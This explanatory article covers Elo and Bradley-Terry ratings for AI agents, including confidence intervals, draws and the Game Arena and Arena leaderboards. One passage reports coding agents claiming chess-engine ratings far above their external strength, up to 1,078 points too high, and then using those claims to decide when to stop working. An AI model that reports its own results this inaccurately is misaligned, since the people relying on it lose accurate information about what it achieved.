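A batch fit uses all the results together. Elo's rule instead takes one game at a time, adjusts the two players' ratings and needs no record of earlier games. Let S be A's result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let E be its expected score, which is the probability of winning that the current ratings imply. The log-likelihood of this one game is

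S·ln E + (1 − S)·ln(1 − E)

Its derivative is S − E with respect to A's score and −(S − E) with respect to B's. Gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood moves each score a small step η in the direction that improves the fit. It is called stochastic when it uses one randomly drawn observation instead of the whole data set. Converted to Elo points, the step is

new R(A) = R(A) + K(S − E)

new R(B) = R(B) − K(S − E)

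where K is 173.7 times η. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, set out this derivation, which Elo himself did not use.

*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that Elo's update matches the likelihood gradient exactly only for the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Elo originally used, the true gradient has an extra factor that grows with the rating gap, from 1.6 at equal strength to 2.4 at a gap of two units. Elo's rule omits this factor, so it gives upsets less weight than maximum likelihood would. Szczecinski considers the difference unimportant in practice because updating after a single game is already an approximation.

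Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1400, with K = 32. The favourite's expected score is 0.76, so it gains 32 × 0.24, or about 7.7 points, for a win and drops 32 × 0.76, or about 24.3, for a loss. If its true win rate is 76%, the rating gap stays the same on average. If the true rate is higher, the gap widens on average until the expected score matches it.

### The choice of K and the order of games

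K sets how far one result moves a rating. With a larger K, a wrong rating is corrected faster, but luck also moves the rating more. A linear approximation gives the size of both effects for two evenly matched agents that play only each other. With K = 32, an error in their rating gap halves in about seven games, but the gap keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 76 points. With K = 8, halving takes about 30 games and the standard deviation is about 37 points. A batch fit is as precise as Elo with K = 32 after about 21 games, and as precise as Elo with K = 8 after about 86. The batch fit keeps getting more precise with more games, while the Elo ratings keep fluctuating by the same amount.

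Giving old results less weight is useful for human players because their skill changes. Chess organisations typically use values of K between 10 and 40, with larger values for newcomers. A trained network with frozen weights does not change in skill, so its first game is as informative as its last, but Elo's rule still gives the latest games the most weight.

The order of the games therefore affects the ratings. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, each wins five of ten games, and ratings are updated with K = 32. If A wins the first five and loses the last five, it finishes 50 points below B. If the order is reversed, it finishes 50 points above B. A batch fit gives them equal ratings in both cases.

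In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) used simulated comparisons of language models to measure how the order of results affects Elo ratings. They generated 1,000 results between two models and shuffled the order. When the stronger model won 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When it won close to 50% of the time, a single ordering could rank the weaker model higher, especially with a high K. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles removed most of the instability.

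However, shuffling does not correct for a slow start. In another of their simulations, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and everyone began at 1400. With K = 1, the average over 100 shuffles wrongly put A below B, at 1434 to 1454. The win probabilities imply 1468 for A, 1461 for B and 1270 for C. B gains points directly by beating C, but A can gain them only from B, and with such a small K, A had not caught up by the last game. A batch fit avoids both the dependence on game order and the slow start, and it takes less computation than 100 shuffles. For an agent that is still training, each saved version can enter the fit as a separate competitor.

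*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports results on real data that are less favourable to batch fitting. It used 244,978 comparisons of 57 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. When model A won most of its comparisons with B, and B won most of its comparisons with C, the batch Bradley-Terry ranking placed them in the order A, B, C 77% of the time, and Elo did so 68% of the time. But Elo was better at predicting the winners of held-out comparisons, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 against 0.82 for Bradley-Terry. Both scored 0.87 on a smaller data set where all models had played about equally often. F1 depends only on which model the ratings favour, so these scores don't show which method gives more accurate probabilities or rating gaps.

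### What is proved about a constant K

*Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026) analyses Elo ratings under ideal conditions, where true skills are fixed, the model is correct and every pair is equally likely to play next. Even then the ratings keep fluctuating, but their probability distribution approaches a single long-run distribution exponentially fast from any reasonable start. For small K, the average distance between ratings and true skills is at most proportional to the square root of K. Dividing K by four should therefore roughly halve the error, as in the fall from 76 to 37 points above.

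The long-run ratings are also slightly biased. In Cortez and Tossounian's simulations of two players, the average rating gap was larger than the true gap. Each player's expected score, averaged over opponents and time, is still exactly right. Both can be true because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so a fluctuating gap must be too large on average for the average prediction to be correct.

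Averaging a player's ratings over time removes much of the fluctuation. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) discarded an initial period and averaged each player's ratings over the rest. They proved that, with a suitably small step size, these averages approach the true ratings at nearly the best rate proven for batch methods. Their proof assumes a cap on ratings, which most real systems lack. The rate again depends on who plays whom, and is slowest when few games connect different groups of players.

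One guarantee holds without any assumption about how results arise. Each game changes a player's rating by K(S − E), so after m games

average of (S − E) = (final rating − initial rating) / (K·m)

A player that has gained 200 points over 1,000 games with K = 32 has won only 0.6 percentage points more often than Elo predicted. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* that this difference goes to zero for every player over any sequence of games, even if skills change or the model is wrong. This result is the game-by-game counterpart of the batch condition on totals, and shares the limitation that predictions that are too high against one opponent can cancel those that are too low against another. It also differs from a regret guarantee, which compares the total prediction error with that of the best fixed ratings.

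These results describe long-run behavior, and the data may end before the ratings converge. Szczecinski examined six years of the world men's football rankings, which use Elo's rule, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged. He also recommends using a different scale for prediction than for updating, because noise makes the gaps between ratings an unreliable guide to the true differences. In his tests, this substantially improved the predictions.

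### Draws and the advantage of moving first

The simplest way to handle a draw is to set S to one half in Elo's rule, or to count the draw as half a win for each side in a batch fit. The totals condition then applies to wins plus half of draws. This gives usable ratings, but the equation does not give the probability of a draw.

Szczecinski and Djebbi worked out which model would make this treatment exact. If p is the logistic probability from the rating gap, a player must win with probability p², lose with probability (1 − p)² and draw with probability 2p(1 − p), as if each game consisted of two independent rounds and ended in a draw when the players won one each. Evenly matched players would then draw half their games. At 1600 against 1400, the favourite would win 58%, draw 37% and lose 6%. If draws in a particular game are much rarer or more common than the model predicts, the ratings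 may still give sensible expected scores, but these three probabilities will be wrong.

Two older models add a parameter for the frequency of draws. In Rao and Kupper's model of 1967, a judge sees the difference between two scores with some error and declares a draw if it seems smaller than a threshold. In Davidson's model of 1970, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw for A have the ratio

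s(A) : s(B) : ν·√(s(A)·s(B))

where ν (nu) sets how common draws are. With ν = 2, this is the model that Szczecinski and Djebbi found behind Elo's rule, with the scores stretched by a factor of two. Davidson's model also matches each agent's wins plus half its draws. With an equal schedule it therefore ranks agents in the same order as the half-win method, though the gaps differ.

A single tie parameter may not be enough. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both single-parameter models to votes from Chatbot Arena, where ties are common, and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. They then let the tie parameter vary from pair to pair by adding a contribution from each chatbot. This reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude, so how often two chatbots tie evidently depends on more than the gap between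 their ratings.

Adding one column to the regression can account for the advantage of moving first or playing at home. For move order, the column contains +1 if the first-named agent moves first and −1 if it moves second, and its coefficient is the advantage in log-odds. Hunter gives the equivalent in terms of strengths, multiplying the strength of the side with the advantage by a constant. The same column can account for a judge's bias toward the answer it reads first.

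Without this column, an agent that moved first more often than its opponents is rated too high. Alternating who starts removes most, but not all, of the bias. Suppose A is three times as strong as B and moving first multiplies strength by 1.5. A wins 82% of the games it starts and 67% of the others, or 74% overall. The odds computed from that average are 2.9 to 1 instead of the true 3 to 1.

### Confidence intervals

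Ratings from a few dozen games are very uncertain. The quickest estimate of this uncertainty uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply it curves at its peak. A flat peak means that quite different scores fit almost equally well. With two agents and n games, the standard error of the gap in log-odds is

1 / √(n·p·(1 − p))

For a 15–5 result, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 0.52, or 90 Elo points. The 95% interval around the estimated 191-point gap runs from about 15 to 367 points. Narrowing the interval to 20 points on either side takes about 1,160 games between evenly matched agents.

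The calculation assumes that the model is correct, the games are independent and there are enough of them for the errors to be roughly normal. It fails for unbeaten agents because their log-likelihood has no peak. Counting draws as half-wins also makes it inaccurate, because draws make results less variable than wins and losses alone. Under the model in which counting draws as half-wins is exact, the usual formula overstates the standard error by a factor of √2.

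The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated fitting. A program draws games at random from the record, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. It fits new ratings to this sample, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of each agent's ratings. This requires neither a normal distribution nor a correct model, but it can only reuse games already in the record. If an agent has lost only one game, about 37% of the samples omit that game, and the agent's rating in those samples is infinite unless the fit includes a prior.

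If many comparisons share a prompt, the program should draw them as a group, as Wang and Deng did with their tasks. Otherwise the intervals are usually too narrow.

Both methods measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of games of the same kind. Daynauth and colleagues note that an interval of about two points either side of a Chatbot Arena rating does not guarantee how well the model will do against opponents it has not met. A rating with a narrow interval can still fail to describe any particular matchup well. In the three-agent example where A and C split their games evenly, a million games in the same proportions would shrink the intervals almost to nothing, but the rating model would still give A an 82% chance of beating C.

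Intervals for single ratings also depend on the reference point. If B is fixed at 1500, it appears to have no uncertainty, and every other agent's interval includes B's share of the uncertainty. An interval for the gap between two agents' ratings does not depend on the reference, so it is better for comparing them. Ranks also need their own calculation, and Fang and colleagues describe bootstrap methods for them.

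### Glicko and TrueSkill

Elo's rule stores one number per player, so a rating of 1600 after five games looks the same as one after 500. Mark Glickman's Glicko system adds a second number, the rating deviation, which works like a standard error. It shrinks as a player competes and grows while the player is inactive. A player with a large deviation gets larger updates, while a result against an opponent with a large deviation counts for less. In effect, each player's K depends on how much is known about both players.

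TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online games, also describes each player's skill by a mean and a standard deviation. It uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one and updates both numbers by approximate Bayesian inference. It can rate games with more than two sides, and it handles teams by treating a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. Both systems were designed for players whose skill changes and who join at different times. For frozen agents with a complete record, a batch fit with a prior can give the same kind of uncertainty estimates without depending on the order of the games.

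## What does a difference between two ratings mean?

A rating gap predicts results. If A is rated D points above B, the model gives A odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, which determine A's expected score, or average points per game. The last column of the table shows roughly how many games it takes to measure each gap as precisely as 100 games measure the gap between equal players.

| Gap | Odds for the stronger side | Its expected score | Weaker side's points in 100 games | Games for equal precision |
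|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% | 43 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% | 36 | 110 |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% | 24 | 140 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 9 | 300 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 1 | 2,550 |

Adding two rating gaps multiplies their odds. A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, so an 800-point gap means 100 to 1. The effect of a rating gain on expected score depends on the existing gap. Gaining 50 rating points raises a player's expected score over 100 games by about seven against an equal opponent, but by less than one against an opponent rated 600 points lower.

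The expected score equals the chance of winning only if there are no draws. At a gap of 100 points, the stronger side has an expected score of 64%. Without draws, it wins 64 games in 100 and loses 36. If 60 of the games are draws, it wins only 34 and loses 6. Its odds of winning a decisive game are then 5.7 to 1, compared with 1.78 to 1 without draws.

In some experiments, a rating gap also corresponds to a ratio of training compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks by self-play on the board game Hex. While extra training still helped, ten times as much compute added about 500 points. Doubling it therefore added about 150 points, enough to score 70% (Jones rounds this to two wins in three). Jones compares this to a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute. The highest number wins, so a player's chance of winning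 is its share of all the numbers drawn. This is the Bradley-Terry equation with compute as strength. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins exactly two games in three, a gap of about 120 points. Jones regards the match with the Hex results as a possible coincidence until someone tests other games.

### Where to put zero

Only differences between ratings affect predictions, so the choice of zero is a convention. Jones rated trained Hex agents relative to perfect play by fixing the rating at 0 for MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. An agent rated −50 should score 43% against perfect play. Adding agents doesn't change this zero point, but most games have no perfect player to test against. The same negative rating can also mean near-random play on a small board and considerable skill on a large one, because random play is further from perfect play on larger boards.

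Another convention sets the weakest agent's rating to zero, so no rating is negative, but the weakest agent is often the hardest to rate. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 3,256 games between chess engines, most of them written by AI coding agents. Two engines written in the typesetting language TeX lost every game, so they had no finite best-fitting rating, and the fitting program stopped at −3,235 and −3,480. The strongest engine was rated 2,094. Setting the weakest engine to zero would change that rating to 5,574, which depends on when the fitting program stopped.

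A frozen reference set prevents new agents from shifting the rating scale. Its members keep fixed ratings, and each new agent is rated from its results against them, but any errors in the fixed ratings carry over to the new agents' ratings.

### Why large gaps are hard to measure

At a gap of 800 points, the estimate depends on very few games. A 99–1 record gives a gap of 798 points, 98–2 gives 676, and 100–0 gives no finite estimate. If the true gap is 800 and there are no draws, a 100-game match ends 100–0 about 37% of the time. Between equal players, changing a 50–50 result to 51–49 moves the estimate by only 7 points.

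A rare upset may also have nothing to do with skill. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its agent beat an earlier learned agent, zero v3, by 22–1, which corresponds to a gap of 537 points. But the one loss was due to a connection failure, and without it the record would set no upper limit on the gap.

The alternative is to add an opponent of intermediate strength. Suppose 400 games are available to measure an 800-point gap between two agents. If the agents play all 400 against each other, the standard error is about 88 points. If each agent instead plays 200 games against an opponent rated halfway between them, the standard error falls to about 60 points.

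The two halves add up to the direct gap only if additivity holds, and it fails when, for example, strength is cyclic. The choice between the logistic and normal curves also matters at this distance. If each step is a 90% win rate, the logistic curve predicts a direct result equivalent to a gap of 763 Elo points, and the normal curve predicts one equivalent to about 910.

Acher and Jézéquel's chess ratings contain larger discrepancies. One engine, written in Ruby, lost every game against five reference opponents, from which they calculated a rating of at most 1,349. They then added games among the agent-written engines and more games against reference opponents closer to each engine's strength, and a fit to all the games rated the Ruby engine at 1,753 ± 55. That margin accounts for chance variation in the games, but not for the gap of about 400 points between the new rating and the earlier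 limit.

Ratings far from the reference opponents also depended heavily on the fitting method. An engine written in APL was rated 686 in the combined fit but 1,373 in a fit that used only games among the agent-written engines and included virtual draws, which pull ratings together. The strongest engine's rating differed by only 49 points between the two fits.

### Ratings from separate pools

If two pools of agents share no opponents, their ratings cannot be compared, because no match result fixes one scale relative to the other. Acher and Jézéquel give the example of human chess players, computer chess leagues and a coding agent's private test matches. All three use Elo points, but they are separate communities, so an 1800 in one is not directly comparable with an 1800 in another.

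Ratings from different games are not on a common scale. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a rating of 1,010 earned first place in a maze game called Rollman, while 2,224 earned only fifteenth place in a combat game called LOTA. Even ratings for one game may be on separate scales. Straka and colleagues ran a new tournament for each training experiment and started every saved version at 1,500. They warn that ratings from different experiments are not comparable.

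A shared opponent makes it possible to compare ratings from two pools. Suppose A has 1700 points in the first pool and B has 1700 in the second. Program C plays in both and has 1500 points in the first and 1600 in the second. A is 200 points above C and B is 100 points above C, so A should be 100 points stronger than B. This again assumes that rating differences add. With several shared opponents, each gives an estimate of the shift between pools. If those estimates differ by more than chance can explain, no single shift can align the two scales.

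### The same agent under different conditions

The shared opponent must also play under the same conditions in both pools, because a rating applies to a network together with its search budget. Jones gave the same trained networks search trees of 1 to 512 positions and found that larger searches could raise their ratings substantially. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, likewise improved play in chess and Go by running more of the search in parallel.

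Speed also affects ratings when games are timed. Acher and Jézéquel had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, translate a Java chess engine into Rust and COBOL. The design stayed the same, but in the combined fit the Rust version received 1,989 points and the slower COBOL version 1,404. In all these games, each side had two minutes plus one second per move, and the engines ran on one kind of laptop. A faster computer can also make a reference opponent stronger even if its settings stay the same.

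For language-model agents, the budget also includes tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads or writes. Yang and colleagues gave seven systems the same allowance of test matches but did not limit tokens. Over the 12 games, the systems used between 260 million and 1,454 million tokens each. One model ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and the other six in Codex, so the ratings compare models together with the software that runs them.

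### A 200-point label worth 100 points

A program's advertised rating may not match its strength in play. Acher and Jézéquel used Claude Code and Codex to produce 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. The agents often estimated their engines' strength by playing them against Stockfish, a leading chess program with a setting that limits its strength to a chosen Elo rating.

Acher and Jézéquel found that raising Stockfish's strength setting from 2400 to 2600 added only about 100 points of playing strength on their hardware. With a true gap of 100 points, the stronger version scores 64% against the weaker one, rather than the 76% that the labels imply. Going from 1800 to 2200 added about 300 points instead of 400. The labels were also too high, with the 2400 setting playing at about 2050. Subtracting a constant from every label would not correct the gaps between them. These figures are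 rough, because calibration of Stockfish's separate skill levels left margins of error of more than 110 points either way.

The coding agents usually rated their engines too high. In the worst case, an engine written in assembly language had a claimed rating of 2481 and an external rating of 1403. Stockfish's labels were only part of the cause. Many of the tests also used very short time limits and only 10 to 30 games per opponent.

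Acher and Jézéquel reran the original tests for 11 engines, and nine results fell within 150 points of the original claims. But for the seven engines with a directly comparable external rating, the repeated results were 348 points too high on average, so repeating the tests did not expose the error. The agents had also used these ratings to decide when to stop improving their engines. In a single further run, an agent given properly calibrated opponents raised its engine from 1,415 to 1,798 points.

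### When is an agent superhuman?

Straka and colleagues used both ratings and direct games to support their claim that an agent was superhuman at Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent learned by playing against itself, then competed on the public one-on-one ladder for two months. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and finished first in all ten weekly standings.

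The site ranks players by their estimated skill minus three times its uncertainty, so a player can rise simply by playing more. Straka and colleagues therefore recalculated ratings from 173,776 games among 14,616 players. They ran Elo with three values of K and ran OpenSkill, a system similar to TrueSkill, with three settings. The agent came first in all six calculations. For Elo, they also resampled whole days of games to estimate how often another player would match or overtake the agent.

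| K | Agent's lead in Elo | Chance that any player matches it | Chance among players with at least 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The lead is similar in all three rows, but the evidence for it varies in strength. With K = 40, a rating mainly reflects a player's last ten or so games, so one of the thousands of players may briefly rise above the agent by luck. With K = 20, the result reaches 95% confidence only against the 571 players with at least 100 games, a cut-off chosen after the fact. OpenSkill gave the agent a 97.7% to 99.3% chance of being stronger than all 571, but this fell to 65% to 72% if uncertainty was assumed to grow while players were inactive.

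The direct games support the claim without any rating model. The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189–67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, by 32–18. These scores correspond to rating gaps of 180 and 100 points. The second result is less conclusive, since a player equal to shimatetsu would do at least as well 3.2% of the time.

The agent's margin over human level is less certain. Straka and colleagues used its games against all humans to estimate that it would break even against an opponent with 132 points on the site's own scale. Its highest-rated human opponent had 109. When they used only games against humans with at least 90 points, the estimate was 123, but the interval ran from 108 to 217.

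### What first place shows

Yang and colleagues tested whether AI agents could write winning game programs by heuristic learning. In this method, an agent studies match results and revises its code while the language model's weights stay fixed. The opponents were 1,920 archived programs from Tsinghua University's annual programming competition, covering 12 games. Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code reached first place in six games, and every other system did so in four or fewer. No system reached first place in the other six games.

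First place meant that the new program had a higher rating than every archived program. Yang and colleagues state that this does not show that the program beats the human leader in direct games or plays optimally. They kept the archived ratings fixed and calculated the new program's rating from its total score plus one virtual draw against an opponent of average rating.

A program could therefore finish first despite losing every game to the previous leader. Suppose the leader has a rating of 1600 and nine other programs have 1400. A new program plays ten games against each, loses all ten to the leader and wins 85 of the other 90. This method gives it a rating of about 1724 and first place.

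The systems could also request up to 16 evaluations against the full set of opponents while improving their programs, and only the best result counted. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the results do not measure performance against unseen opponents. When luck affects the games, taking the best of several evaluations also tends to overstate a program's rating.

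## How are language-model agents ranked today, and how stable are the rankings?

Two large public projects rank language models by pairwise comparison. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, run Game Arena, where models play games against each other. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, people vote between two models' answers. Both projects fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the results at once and publish the scores on an Elo-like scale.

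### Game Arena

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena as of November 2026, when 39 models from four companies had played 147,015 matches. Five of its ten games are board games in which both players see everything: chess, checkers, four in a row, dots and boxes, and lines of action. Three involve hidden information. These are poker, a bargaining game and Dark Hex, in which a player cannot see the opponent's stones. In the other two, Word Association and the Coin Game, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another.

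Each match counts as a single win, draw or loss, even a poker match of 100 hands. In games where the starting position or seat may matter, the two models can swap places and replay from the same random seed. Each game has its own Bradley-Terry fit, which gives the lowest-rated model a rating of zero. The intervals come from 500 bootstrap resamples. These are the five highest chess ratings among the 39 models, with those models' ratings on the combined leaderboard, which has a different zero point.

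| Model | Chess rating (95% interval) | Combined rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 (1,608–1,687) | 424 (416–432) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 (1,422–1,496) | 266 (259–273) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 (1,400–1,467) | 313 (306–321) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,399 (1,352–1,438) | 222 (215–229) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,372 (1,334–1,406) | 361 (354–368) |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the second-placed model at chess by 188 points, which gives it an expected score of about 75% against that model. The second and third ratings are too close to tell which model is second, since they are only 23 points apart and their intervals overlap.

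### Which matches to skip

Playing every pair equally often wastes matches on pairs whose order is already clear. Game Arena therefore uses a scheduler, a program that decides about every four minutes which matches to request next. For each pair in each game, it divides the estimated rating gap by the gap's standard error and converts the result into a confidence that the order is right. A pair keeps its full allowance of matches up to 95% confidence, and the allowance then shrinks to zero at 100%.

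In chess, a pair can play at most 40 games, 20 in each seating order. A gap of 100 points with a standard error of 50 gives 97.7% confidence and lowers the limit to 32 games. A gap of 150 points with the same standard error gives 99.9% confidence and lowers the limit to two. Results against shared opponents also reduce the standard error, so a pair can need very few direct games, though this saving depends on additivity.

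The scheduler used 61.7% fewer matches than the 384,200 needed to play every scheduled pair to its limit, which cut the cost at the models' listed prices from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Plomecka and colleagues report that the scheduler mistakenly counted each match in the two team games as four results, so it overstated the certainty of its estimates and stopped some pairs too early. The saving in matches was 61.9% in the other eight games, which the error did not affect. If every pair in the team games had played to its limit, the saving over all ten games would have been 53.3%, so a correct scheduler would have saved between 53.3% and 61.7%.

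Plomecka and colleagues checked whether skipping matches distorts the ranking by replaying the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 possible games. The scheduler used 1,462 games on average and put 98.9% of model pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly over all pairs. The scheduler also matched the full tournament's top five in all 200 replays, while even spreading did so in 54.5%.

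The scheduler did not improve the ratings, which had a typical error of 36 points, compared with 34 for even spreading. It also didn't help identify the winner. The full tournament put its top two models only 7 points apart, a gap that chance could easily explain, and the scheduler reversed their order in 77.5% of the replays. The test covered only one game, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the scheduler loses in poker or bargaining.

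### Combining ten games into one rating

The combined leaderboard fits one score per model to the results of all ten games. Each match is weighted by 1 divided by the number of matches in that game, so every game has the same total weight. Without these weights, poker would supply 20% of the evidence and chess 6%, because each pair of models is allowed more matches in poker. The weighting makes one chess match count as much as 3.4 poker matches.

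Equal weights still reflect a judgement about what to measure. The five board games with full information make up half of the total, and they may largely test the same skills. A model that is good at these games therefore gains more than one that is good at negotiation, and adding a sixth such game would increase that advantage.

A single score also hides large differences between games. Claude Opus 5 is 26 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the combined leaderboard, which corresponds to an expected score of 54%. But GPT-5.6 Sol is 442 points ahead in chess, where it won all eight of their games, and Claude Opus 5 is 284 points ahead in checkers, where it won all four. The rating for a specific game is therefore a better guide when choosing a model to play it.

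Plomecka and colleagues compared the combined ranking with six alternatives, including an unweighted fit, an average of win rates, an average of ranks and equal weights for categories of games. Each alternative reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and no model moved more than five places. At least four of the top five models stayed in the top five. The same four models also stayed in the top four places when any one game was left out. The order at the top therefore depends little on the aggregation rule, at least among these ten games. Further down, many models are too close to rank, and only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs differ by more than chance can explain.

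The ratings are less stable than the ranking. In one simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn and let the scheduler add it again as if it were new. The three highest-ranked models ended up 61 to 71 points below their original combined ratings, although the bootstrap intervals extend only about 8 points either way. Chance in the simulated results accounted for at most 2.5 points, and the rest came from the choice of opponents, which the bootstrap intervals do not take into account. The simulation scheduled fewer one-sided matches than the live system had, and when a model's strength differs between games, no single score fits both close and one-sided matches.

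Ratings also depend on the harness, the program that connects a model to a game. Eight models played again after a harness update, and their combined ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Among 15 models that had not changed, only 2 of 105 pairs swapped places between the two releases, even though 16 new models had joined.

### Arena: votes as contests

On Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site originally used Elo's game-by-game update and now uses a batch Bradley-Terry fit, but people still call its scores Elo ratings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena counted a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, which is equivalent to scoring a tie as half a win.

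Arena multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings. The result matches the chess scale only if the fitted scores are base-10 logarithms. The current software gives extra weight to votes on models with few comparisons. According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software calculates confidence intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap, one of several changes that made it more than 30 times faster.

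An Arena rating measures how often users prefer a model's answers on the prompts they happen to enter. Users may favour a longer or better formatted answer over a more accurate one.

### Separating style from the model

In August 2024, Arena began to publish a second ranking that adjusts for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added covariates, which are measured features of each comparison, to the logistic regression. With answer length as the only covariate, the model is

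log-odds that A wins = u(A) − u(B) + γ·z

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

where γ (gamma) is the effect of length, which the regression estimates together with the models' scores. Dividing by the total makes z a relative difference. It is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

Suppose that γ is 1 and that A's answers are three times as long as B's, so z is 0.5. If A wins 62% of the votes, its log-odds of winning are also about 0.5, so length explains the whole lead and the two models get equal scores. The regression can estimate γ because each model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt.

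Li and colleagues adjusted the rankings for answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

The adjusted scores estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. They don't show that users preferred the longer answers because of their length. Li and colleagues point out that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. In that case, the adjustment removes some of the model's real advantage.

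The same difficulty arises with agents that carry out whole tasks. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on data analyses by 12 models. Users tended to prefer the analysis that had taken longer and contained more figures and tables, even after the regression controlled for which models were competing. Users are unlikely to value the wait itself. The reason they gave most often was completeness, so run time may partly reflect thoroughness, in which case adjusting for it would penalise thorough agents.

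### Test questions as opponents

An ordinary benchmark can also be scored this way by treating each question as an opponent that a model beats by answering correctly. The log-odds of a correct answer then equal the model's score minus the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, widely used in educational testing. Suppose A answers 90% of equally difficult questions correctly and B answers 75%. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so A is 191 Elo points ahead. If their errors on these questions are independent, A alone is right on 22.5% and B alone on 7.5%, so A also leads by 3 to 1 on the questions that only one of them answers correctly. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) mentions a similar use in RedTeam Arena, which uses one scale to rate players, models and the phrases that players try to make the models produce.

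### Private tests and uneven sampling

A leaderboard can mislead even if every vote is honest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4.

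Choosing the variant with the highest score favours variants that scored well by chance. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. With errors of that size, the best of 10 identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

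Real variants also differ in quality, which increases the gain from choosing the best one. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another they report about 50 points from testing 20.

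Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Uneven sampling does not bias a Bradley-Terry fit if the equation holds, but it leaves rarely shown models with wider intervals. The larger concern is that companies receive the prompts sent to their models and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

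"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Models that stop appearing keep scores based on older prompts and opponents, while newer models face different ones.

### Arena's replies

Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't just report their highest test score. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this didn't address the main point, since a company can still test dozens of models and release the one that scored best. According to The Decoder, Arena also disputed that testing more variants automatically gives an advantage.

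LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the selection bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. LMArena promised to mark retired models and to state publicly that every company may test several variants. If a company tests more than 10 variants at once, LMArena will label the published score provisional until the released model has 2,000 new votes.

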